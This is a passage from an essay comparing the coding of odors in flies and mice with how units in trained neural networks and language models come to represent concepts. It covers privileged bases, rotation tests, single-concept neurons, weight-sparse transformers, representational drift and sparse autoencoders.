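The result also challenges the argument less than it first appears to. The fly has about as many glomeruli as receptor types, so each type can have its own channel. The compression layer has fewer units than the input layer mainly because many sensory neurons have the same receptor. The experiment does not show what training would do if the compression layer had to carry more independent signals than it had units.

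*Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding* notes another limit of the work by Wang and colleagues, which simulated receptors whose activity, unlike that of real receptors, was independent and evenly spread over its range. The paper's own model had no odors to classify, but in many of its simulations each neuron again came to express one receptor type, and each glomerulus collected signals from one type of neuron.

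A small example shows why separation can help. In the model, each neuron has a fixed budget of expression to divide among receptor types. Suppose two neurons divide theirs between receptors 1 and 2, one in the proportions 0.8 and 0.2 and the other in the proportions 0.2 and 0.8. If the neurons respond in proportion to their inputs, the difference between their signals is

$$(0.8r_1+0.2r_2)-(0.2r_1+0.8r_2)=0.6(r_1-r_2).$$

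With one receptor type each, the difference would be $r_1-r_2$. Mixing shrinks the difference to 60 percent of that while the noise stays the same, so scaling the difference back up also multiplies the noise by about 1.67.

Separation had no advantage when the simulated noise was extremely low, where neurons with one receptor type and neurons with several did equally well. They also did about equally well when the receptors had very similar tuning, since mixing near-duplicates loses little. Both conditions are compatible with all the premises of the reconstructed argument, so again the premises do not determine whether units will be mixed.

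Deshpande built a bottleneck of simulated receptors and glomeruli into a network that finds the names of people, places and organizations in text. With only 1,000 training sentences, at least one smell-inspired version had the best average score in each of six languages, though in most languages it barely beat an ordinary narrow layer. The receptor units also became specialized, but Deshpande measured specialization as the gap between a unit's highest and lowest average response, divided by the highest. A unit that responds equally to people and places and never to organizations gets a perfect score, so the measure cannot show that a unit matches one concept. The training also penalized overall activity and similarity between units, which would encourage specialization by itself.

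### Why the choice of axes sometimes matters

In the odor model, the fixed budget penalized mixing. If rotating a code's axes carried no penalty, training would not favor units with a single meaning. A layer has a privileged basis when something in the system penalizes such rotation.

The residual stream of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, largely keeps it. Each component of the model reads the stream $h$ by multiplying it by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, and writes to it by adding a vector multiplied by another matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$. Let $Q$ be any rotation. An engineer could replace every $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$ and every $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$. Because $Q^\top Q$ leaves every vector unchanged,

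$$W_{\text{in}}Q^\top QW_{\text{out}}=W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}},$$

and the signal that passes from one component to another stays the same. Every coordinate of the stream now means something different, yet the model gives the same answers. The freedom is not quite complete in practice. Common training methods scale the adjustment of each weight separately, for instance, and that depends on the choice of axes.

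If the neurons have a ReLU, however, rotating a layer's values before the ReLU and rotating them back afterward can change the output. Suppose a layer has computed the two values 1 and −1. The ReLU changes them to 1 and 0. If an engineer first rotates the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, a feature that lies along one neuron's axis can pass through it without affecting the other neurons, while a feature spread over several neurons is subject to several thresholds.

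Receptors similarly have privileged axes because each type saturates separately. A rotated axis would be a weighted sum of several receptors' responses, often with negative weights, and no protein in the nose computes such a sum. But a privileged basis does not give each unit one meaning. OR2W1 responds to many different odorants, though it is as natural a unit as any specialist receptor.

### The rotation test

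Bau and colleagues tested whether concepts favor the neuron axes in an image classifier by rotating its space of activations. A random rotation reduced the number of concepts matched to an axis by 80 percent, and partial rotations produced smaller drops that grew with the angle. If interpretable directions were common everywhere in the space, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, the number should have stayed about the same.

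To decide whether an axis matched a concept, Bau and colleagues marked the places in the pictures where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5 percent. They then divided the area shared by these places and the labelled concept by the total area covered by either, and counted a score above 0.04 as a match. This threshold is low. If a unit and a concept each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of eight pixels is enough, because the total area is then 192 pixels and the score is 0.042. But the threshold was the same before and after rotation, so it cannot easily explain the drop, and they report that other thresholds did not change their qualitative results.

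In the fly, the same procedure could combine the glomerulus DA2, which isolates geosmin, with DL5, which is more broadly tuned. Replacing their two readings with a sum and a difference would keep all the information, but both new readings would generally respond to several odorants, and the one that isolated geosmin would be lost. Anatomy gives the fly some axes that match single odorants, and the rotation test suggests that training gave AlexNet some axes that match single visual concepts.

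### Neurons that respond to one concept

Some of these neurons are easy to describe. Bau and colleagues show one that detects table lamps, from a network trained to classify places, and another that detects bicycle wheels, from an object classifier. Language models have similar neurons, especially when engineers design for them. Bricken recalls one-layer models with SoLU, a function meant to encourage features to line up with neurons, in which researchers found neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capital letters. Bricken adds that SoLU may have made some neurons easier to interpret in exchange for making others harder.

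The thesis also compares neurons with dictionary items across two models that differed only in their random starting points. The researchers matched each dictionary item in one model to the item in the other with the most similar activity, then did the same for neurons. The typical correlation between matches was 0.72 for dictionary items and 0.46 for neurons. If both models had learned the same concepts and each concept had its own neuron, the neurons should have matched about as well as the items. The comparison somewhat favors the dictionaries, because each item was matched against 4,096 candidates and each neuron against only 512.

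*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that single neurons play a larger role. The study examined neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which apply a fixed function to each neuron separately. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model made a verb agree with its subject. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their activity changed the answer. Describing the model's computation in terms of neurons was as sparse as describing it in terms of a sparse autoencoder's features.

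*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings by Tigges and colleagues for a much newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which short descriptions of neurons could predict when the neurons would be strongly active. Transcoders are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate what a layer computes. The full title of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise".

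These results make it harder to dismiss neurons as units of analysis. But a task can depend on few neurons even if each has several meanings. Similarly, an odor activates few Kenyon cells in the fly, but each of those cells also responds to other odors. The hundred neurons that control verb agreement may also take part in many other tasks. And descriptions that predict when a neuron is strongly active may miss what it does when it is weakly active.

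### Weight-sparse transformers

If the task alone caused mixing, changing how a network is trained would make little difference. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, so that about one in four was nonzero.

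Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, which favors keeping it in one place. The restriction also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because a rotation would generally make zeros in the weight matrices nonzero.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still perform it with everything else held at its average activity. These parts, called circuits, had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally accurately. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task.

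In one task, the model must close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task uses two neurons in an early layer. One is positive for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so its sign indicates the type. A later component uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal. Gao and colleagues describe the whole mechanism with 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and nine connections.

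One neuron represents "is a quotation mark" and the other represents "which type", so each has one meaning. An observer who instead listed "single quotation mark" and "double quotation mark" as the concepts would find that both neurons respond to both. The model uses the pair of concepts that suits its task, much as a network that multiplies two numbers may use neurons for their sum and difference.

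A second circuit closes nested lists. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the preceding text to measure how deeply the lists are nested. The researchers predicted that extra text would dilute the average and mislead the model, and it did. The same method also worked on ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction is stronger evidence than a plausible label because it tests the description of the units on inputs that the researchers had not used to form it.

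When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes of the quotation circuit on the full range of code, only some responded to exactly one thing. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach from neurons to weights, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

In models of the same total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Making a model wider, with the same number of nonzero weights, improved both its predictions and its interpretability. This fits the idea that a shortage of units encourages mixing, but it is not a clean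 test, because each neuron and channel in the wider models also had fewer connections.

The experiment still rules out the general claim that network units will not match concepts. Networks trained on the same kind of text can differ greatly in how well single units match concepts, depending on training conditions.

### Which facts about smell count as evidence

Scarce channels, sparse inputs and population readout are the properties of smell that matter for this prediction, because they describe a coding problem that a network can also face, whatever it is made of. The model in *Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding* supports the role of scarcity within smell itself. With the number of odorants fixed at 1,000, adding receptor types produced more specialists, which the paper defines as receptors at least 100 times as sensitive to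 one odorant as to nearly all others. These specialists still had ordinary sensitivities to most odorants, so the model kept much of its broad tuning even with more channels.

The most familiar fact about the code is promiscuous binding, in which one receptor accepts many molecules, but it adds little to the argument. If it results from the loose fit between molecules and proteins, it gives no reason to expect the same of artificial neurons, which have no binding sites. If broad tuning instead helps the animal, as the same model suggests, it helps because there are many odorants and few receptors. The argument already relies on that fact, so adding broad tuning would count the same evidence twice.

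People's failure to name the odorants in a mixture does not help predict whether network units will match concepts, because limits on attention, memory or vocabulary could cause the same failure with any code. Even a person with a separate neural pathway (a "labelled line") for each of 10,000 odorants might struggle to name more than four of them at once.

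## Where smell and trained networks differ: labels, continuity and learning

Nobody gives a newborn mouse a list of the odorants that activate each receptor, or a language model a list of features to represent. A channel can still have a fixed meaning without such labels, as long as the same things keep activating it and later stages keep using its signal in the same way. The first stages of smell meet this condition fairly well, but the mouse's olfactory cortex seems not to. A network meets it at every layer once training has stopped.

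### Receptor maps in the nose

A receptor's protein determines which odorants activate it, and the wiring that carries its signal is also regular. Until recently, researchers thought that the nose had only a few broad zones, and that each sensory neuron chose roughly at random from the receptors available in its zone. NIH's *Scientists create detailed map of odor receptors* (2026) describes two April 2026 studies that found much more order in how receptors are arranged.

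Bintu, Isogai and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial organization and detection of social odors in mouse primary olfactory system*, mapped nearly all of the mouse's roughly 1,100 receptor types in tissue from 13 mice, using fluorescent probes that give each receptor's RNA its own barcode. Neurons with the same receptor mostly lie in a ring, and the rings of different receptors overlap and widen gradually from the center of the tissue to its edge. Brann, Tsukahara and colleagues (2026), in *A spatial code governs olfactory receptor choice and aligns sensory maps*, report that each receptor has its own average height in the nose. A gradient in the signaling molecule retinoic acid helps determine which receptors a neuron at a given height is likely to express.

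The order carries over to the olfactory bulb. Bintu and colleagues traced 641 receptor types to their glomeruli in two mice, and the positions in the left and right bulbs matched to within about 250 micrometers. That is the width of one or two glomeruli, according to Harvard MCB's *Mapping the Sense of Smell, Molecule by Molecule*. In the same piece, Bintu calls the wiring genetically programmed and "not learned".

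These maps show where receptors are located, not what their activity means. Receptors with similar protein sequences tend only weakly to lie near one another in the nose. Sequence similarity and the distance between genes together accounted for only 5.6 percent of the variation in how much two receptors' neurons overlapped. Location does carry information for some odors, since the smells of other mice and of predators activated distinct regions of the nose and bulb. The response at a given location can also change with the animal's condition. NIH reports that the scent of pups activated more receptor types in mothers than in virgin females.

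Artificial neurons have no addresses of this kind. Suppose a layer computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, and an engineer uses a matrix $P$ to put its neurons in a different order. Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, reordering the neurons before or after $\sigma$ has the same effect, so

$$W_{\text{out}}P^\top\sigma(PW_{\text{in}}x)=W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x).$$

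The model gives the same answers whatever order its neurons are in, as long as each keeps its connections. Nothing therefore makes two training runs from different random starting points put a concept at the same position. A physiologist can look for a known glomerulus in roughly the same place in a new mouse. A researcher who has labelled one model's neurons has to compare activity to find their counterparts in another model.

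### Drift in the piriform cortex

The mouse's piriform cortex, which receives much of the bulb's output, looks very different when researchers follow it for weeks. For *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2020, published in *Nature* in 2021), Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues cemented fine electrode probes to the skulls of six mice and recorded from 379 cells over 32 days. Every eight days, the mice smelled the same four or eight odorants seven times each.

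Only 2.8 percent of the cells had stable responses throughout. One set of trials predicted 94 percent of the variation in response strength on other trials the same day, 52 percent when the trials were eight days apart, and 8 percent when they were 32 days apart. The researchers also trained a linear classifier, which identifies odors from weighted sums of the cells' activity. Using only the first 200 milliseconds after the first sniff, it was right 74 percent of the time on the day it was trained and 33 percent of the time 32 days later. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time.

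At the end, about the same share of cells responded to an odor as at the beginning, and a classifier trained and tested on the same day did only slightly worse. Same-day classifiers can work even when a classifier trained on an earlier day fails. For example, suppose odor A activates cell 1 and odor B activates cell 2, and a month later the cells have swapped odors. The two cells distinguish the odors perfectly on both days, but a classifier trained on the first day will get every odor wrong a month later.

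The mice still fled from an odor they had learned to associate with a shock, although its pattern of activity drifted about as fast as those of neutral odors. Daily exposure slowed the drift to about 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odors. Two patterns 90 degrees apart would have nothing in common. After the daily exposure stopped, the patterns for both kinds of odor drifted at 1.0 degree a day.

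Over weeks of recording, electrodes may lose some cells and pick up their neighbors, which could look like drift. Schoonover and colleagues answer this concern well by showing that responses to familiar and unfamiliar odors drifted at different rates in the same cells during the same sessions, whereas losing cells would have affected both.

Changes in behavior are harder to exclude. *Experience and behavior modulate piriform cortex odor representation in freely moving mice* describes five days of recordings in which responses also became less consistent, partly because the mice investigated the odors less. On trials with more investigation, researchers could identify odors more accurately over time. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* makes a similar point about many other brain areas. Schoonover and colleagues argue that shifts in arousal would make responses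 fluctuate around an average, whereas the changes they saw accumulated. The effects of a steady loss of interest would accumulate too, but it should also have reduced the share of cells that responded. That share stayed the same, so loss of interest probably explains only part of the drift.

*Transient and Persistent Representations of Odor Value in Prefrontal Cortex* (2020) reports that piriform responses were largely unchanged while mice learned what odors predicted. This also seems to conflict with drift, but the result concerns the effect of learning a new association, and Schoonover and colleagues likewise found that the shock made little difference to the rate of drift.

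### Stable input and unstable cortex

The drift does not seem to come mainly from the bulb. Shani-Narkiss, Beniaguev and colleagues (2023), in *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb*, imaged the same 126 mitral cells four weeks apart. In awake mice, a classifier for 11 odors was right 52 percent of the time on the same day and 33 percent across the four weeks, still well above the 9 percent expected from guessing. Anesthesia changed the code much more than four weeks did. A classifier trained on awake mice and tested on anesthetized ones, or the reverse, was right only 18 percent of the time on the same day.

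In *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds amid adaptation*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that mitral cell responses drifted over days of repeated exposure, but the relations between the responses to different odors remained stable. A later stage could correct for this kind of drift fairly easily. If all the responses have rotated together, rotating the readout's weights in the same way restores its output, as it would in a language model's residual stream. If the responses occupy ten dimensions, ten suitably different odors are enough to determine the rotation. The brain could then recognize other odors without relearning each one. This method would probably fail in the piriform cortex, where the relations between the responses to dissimilar odors also changed.

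The cause of the cortical drift is still uncertain. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that the piriform cortex's disorderly wiring causes it. When a cell in the visual cortex loses a connection, the replacement probably carries a similar signal, because neighboring inputs come from neighboring parts of the retina. In the piriform cortex, the replacement could carry almost any signal. But drift also occurs in the visual cortex. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* studies it, and *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) notes that visual responses were stable over weeks for simple moving stripes but changed considerably for natural films.

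*Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* proposes that the drift is caused by new neurons, which join the bulb throughout a mouse's life. In its simulation, replacing some of these neurons each day left the bulb's overall code nearly unchanged but made the cortical code drift. The journal's editors called the evidence on this point incomplete because the simulated mitral cells varied more than real ones do. A reviewer pointed to recent work that found structure in the connections from the bulb to the cortex, which also counts somewhat against the explanation based on disorderly wiring.

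How mice recognize odors for months is therefore an open question. The bulb also sends its fairly stable signals to several other areas. One of these may store what an odor means, and the piriform cortex may serve as what Schoonover and colleagues call a "scratch pad". *Wider Than the Sky* uses the drift to argue that smell favors flexibility over fixed maps, but given the 2026 maps, that argument can apply only to the cortex.

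### Frozen weights

Training an artificial network adjusts a layer's features together with the later weights that use them, and engineers freeze both when training ends. If someone runs the same text through the model a year later, each direction will have the same activation and the later layers will use it in the same way. A sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations will still work, whereas a classifier trained on piriform activity is nearly useless after a month.

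The contrast depends more on whether learning continues than on whether the network is a brain or a machine. A simulated expansion layer that keeps learning after it has mastered its task drifts much as the piriform cortex does. Each stimulus changes the weights slightly, and these changes add up. The patterns for the most frequent stimuli drift most slowly. Further training can likewise change what a direction does in a language model, so researchers need to recheck any feature labels afterward.

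### The first receptors to respond

Smell also seems to be continuous, unlike a network, since the set of active receptors changes as an odorant's concentration rises. One proposal, called primacy coding, is that the brain copes with this by identifying an odorant from the few receptor types that respond first.

Suppose four receptor types respond to odorant A when its concentration in the nose reaches 1, 2, 10 and 50. The concentration rises steadily during a sniff and peaks after 100 milliseconds. If the peak is 5, receptors 1 and 2 respond after 20 and 40 milliseconds, and the other two don't respond. If the peak is 100, all four respond, but receptors 1 and 2 still respond first, after 1 and 2 milliseconds. Odorant B might activate the same four receptors in the order 3, 4, 1, 2. At high concentrations both odorants activate every receptor, so the brain could distinguish them only by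 the order of the responses. The delay before the first response also indicates how concentrated the odorant is.

A rival proposal, the order code, uses the whole sequence of responses, not just the first few. In *Order code in the olfactory system* (2025), Samoilova, Harvey and colleagues compared it with the primacy code by imaging glomeruli in mice. One of their datasets covered 65 odorants at two concentrations and 429 glomeruli in two animals. Both codes could identify odors across concentrations and across mice. Primacy did about as well as the order code even though it discards most of the information, which suggests that the later responses add little to identification. The comparison shows what an observer can extract from the glomeruli, but mice may use something else.

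Normalization, which the fly's antennal lobe uses, is another way to recognize an odor at different strengths. Samoilova and colleagues object that it depends on total activity, which isn't available until the slowest glomeruli have responded, and that this seems too late for decisions an animal makes early in a sniff.

### How second-order cells keep track of strength

Because of normalization, the average activity of second-order neurons in locusts, zebrafish and mice barely changes when an odor's concentration rises a thousandfold or more. This helps an animal identify the odor, but to track the odor to its source, the animal also needs to know how strong it is.

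The differences between cells still carry information about concentration. Of 110 locust projection neurons, about 31 percent responded more as concentration rose, 26 percent responded less, and the rest changed direction partway. Each concentration therefore has its own combination of active cells, even though the average response is flat. A simple classifier identified the concentration correctly 100 percent of the time in locusts and 97 percent in mice. It learned each odor separately, so the result shows that the concentration of a known odor can be recovered, but not that the same rule would work for a new odor.

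Normalization can produce this variety by itself. Suppose two sensory channels fire at rates of 8 and 2 for a weak odor, and 10 and 30 for a strong one. Their shares of the total change from 80 and 20 percent to 25 and 75 percent. The first channel's normalized response falls although its input has risen, and the average share stays at 50 percent. The shares change because the second channel's rate grows by a larger factor than the first's. If both rates had doubled, the shares would have stayed the same, and a later stage could not use them to distinguish the two concentrations.

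Mammals also have a more direct record of odor concentration in the olfactory bulb's tufted cells, which generally respond more as concentration rises. These cells are about three times as active as mitral cells, so they probably use more energy.

### Graded activations, timing and basic odors

A language model's input consists of separate word pieces, but its activations are graded numbers, so the difference from smell is not simply that networks are discrete and smell is continuous. A feature can be weakly or strongly present, and later layers can respond to the difference. Most language models also rescale the activation vector before each layer processes it, which keeps the proportions between its entries but discards much of its overall size, roughly as normalization does in the olfactory bulb.

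Timing is a clearer difference. When a network layer processes an input, each neuron has one value, and no neuron signals a strong feature by responding sooner. In the nose, the order and speed of responses can also carry information, so a response matrix that records only their final strengths describes a nose less completely than it describes a network layer.

Researchers who study smell also have no agreed set of basic odors. Color vision has three kinds of cone, and someone describing an image network can refer to edges, positions and hues that everyone else can recognize. Amoore's seven primary odors did not lead to anything comparable. Samoilova and colleagues found that ten dimensions preserve about 96 percent of the differences between the glomeruli's responses, but these dimensions are not basic odors. Their method uses only the distances between glomeruli, which stay the same however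 the ten axes are rotated, so the result does not identify one set of axes as the real ones. Nobody has an agreed list of basic features for language models either, so smell and language models are more alike in this respect than the contrast with vision suggests.

### Evolution and gradient descent

Receptor tuning comes from chemistry and evolution. A mouse's experiences do not change which molecules fit its receptors, although they may change how it responds to them. A network's features come from gradient descent, which adjusts every weight $w$ after each batch of examples:

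$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

Here $L$ is the network's error and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The derivative gives each weight its own correction. Natural selection is less specific, because a change in one receptor spreads only if it affects how many descendants the whole animal leaves. Gradient descent can also change, in one step, both a feature and the weights that use it, whereas a mouse inherits its receptors and then has to learn what most of their signals predict.

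Different processes can still arrive at similar codes, so how a code arose is weak evidence about what it will look like. In the simulated odor classifier that Michalowski describes, training produced much of the fly's layout from connections that started without structure.

Noise may be a more important difference between the nose and a trained network. Bintu and colleagues found the most common receptors in more than 350 neurons per slice of tissue, while about 5 percent of receptor types averaged less than one neuron per slice. Pooling 350 neurons can reduce random error about 19-fold, compared with about fivefold for the 24 neurons of a typical fly glomerulus. Averaging out this error is one reason for the nose to have many neurons with the same receptor. A trained network doesn't need such copies because it gives essentially the same activations every time it receives the same input.

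### Who can check the answer?

A chemist can test a theory of smell by mixing known amounts of known odorants and checking whether the theory recovers them. In the equation $y=Ax$, which describes receptors whose responses to different odorants add together, the experimenter chooses the odorant amounts $x$, measures the receptor responses $y$ and works out the response matrix $A$. Someone else can then test that matrix on a new mixture.

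A researcher who studies a language model has the activations $y$, but has to infer both the features' directions $A$ and their strengths $x$. Many pairs fit equally well, because for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$y=Ax=(AM^{-1})(Mx).$$

A sparse autoencoder narrows the choice by favoring solutions in which few features are active at once. This assumes that the model itself works that way, and a good fit does not prove it. A chemist in the same position would have readings from thousands of unmarked bottles and would have to infer both the possible ingredients and how each one affects every receptor.

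A chemist can list the molecules in a bottle, but a brain may represent something else, such as a molecular shape or whether a smell means food. A network researcher also knows the input exactly, down to the last character. Neither has an independent list of what the system represents. The chemist's advantage is only that identifying the molecules is itself a hard and useful problem with a checkable answer, whereas identifying the words in a model's input is trivial.

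In other ways the network is easier to study. Researchers can record every neuron, repeat an input exactly and change one activation at a time, whereas Schoonover and colleagues typically recorded about 100 cells in a session. Interventions on a network can provide good evidence for a proposed feature by showing that it affects the network's behavior as predicted, but they cannot show that the list of features is complete. Only toy models, whose designers chose the features in advance, have something like the chemist's list.

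This also limits the comparison between sparse autoencoders and expansion layers. The fly uses its Kenyon cells to learn about odors, whereas an observer adds a sparse autoencoder to a model after training, and deleting it would not change the model's behavior. Unlike a Kenyon cell's response, which is part of how the fly works, a dictionary item is therefore a hypothesis about how the model works.

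An autoencoder has to reconstruct the model's activations, and researchers hope that the items in its dictionary will make sense to people. Kenyon cells only have to keep the fly's memories of different odors apart, and largely random wiring is good enough for that. So the success of the fly's expansion layer isn't evidence that the dictionary items are the model's own features.

### Young on smell and concepts

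People can tell many odors apart but are bad at naming them. In experiments, they correctly name between about 26 and 60 percent of odorants. Young argues in *Smell's puzzling discrepancy* that this is because representations of smells and concepts combine their parts differently. A complex representation is compositional if its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. When concepts combine, their parts remain available, so anyone who understands "red square" can also think about red things and squares. Young argues that smell has a more minimal, "non-decomposable" kind of composition, which the systems for concepts and words cannot readily use.

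Odor perception may work roughly like addition. The total 7 depends on the numbers added, but nobody can tell from the total whether they were 3 and 4 or 5 and 2. If so, someone could reliably tell two odors apart without being able to say what either was made of.

Young supports the argument by comparing smells with faces. People who cannot identify a face can often recall other facts about the person, but people who cannot identify an odor generally cannot recall other facts about it. Attention and vocabulary do not seem to fully explain the difficulty of naming odors, since perfumers and coffee experts also have trouble. Young cites the estimate of a trillion distinguishable odors, which has serious mathematical problems, but the argument depends only on people distinguishing many more odors than they can name.

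The proposal fits people's difficulty identifying the ingredients of mixtures better than their difficulty naming the smell of peanut butter. To name a familiar smell, a person only has to connect the whole pattern with a word, not take it apart. Young discusses and builds on a rival explanation, that the brain's areas for smell and language are poorly connected. This could account for the difficulty with naming without any difference in format.

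If Young is right, language models differ from smell in this respect. Training adjusts all of a language model's layers together to predict words, so no part of it has to translate from a system that developed separately. Its features may still be impossible to tell apart in particular cases. In the toy model with five features in two dimensions, two features active together produced the same activations as a third feature alone. That failure depends on which features are active together, whereas Young's proposal concerns how smell combines its parts in general.

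| | Smell in the mouse | A trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| What determines a unit's response | At the receptors, proteins shaped by evolution | Weights set by gradient descent |
| Same position in another individual | Nearly, for glomeruli | No |
| Same response a month later | Largely in the bulb, hardly at all in the piriform cortex | Yes, while the weights stay frozen |
| Information in response times | Order and delay can both carry it | None within a layer |
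| What an observer can check independently | The ingredients of the stimulus | The input text, but not a list of features |
| Sparse expansion | Part of the brain | Added by an observer, in a sparse autoencoder |
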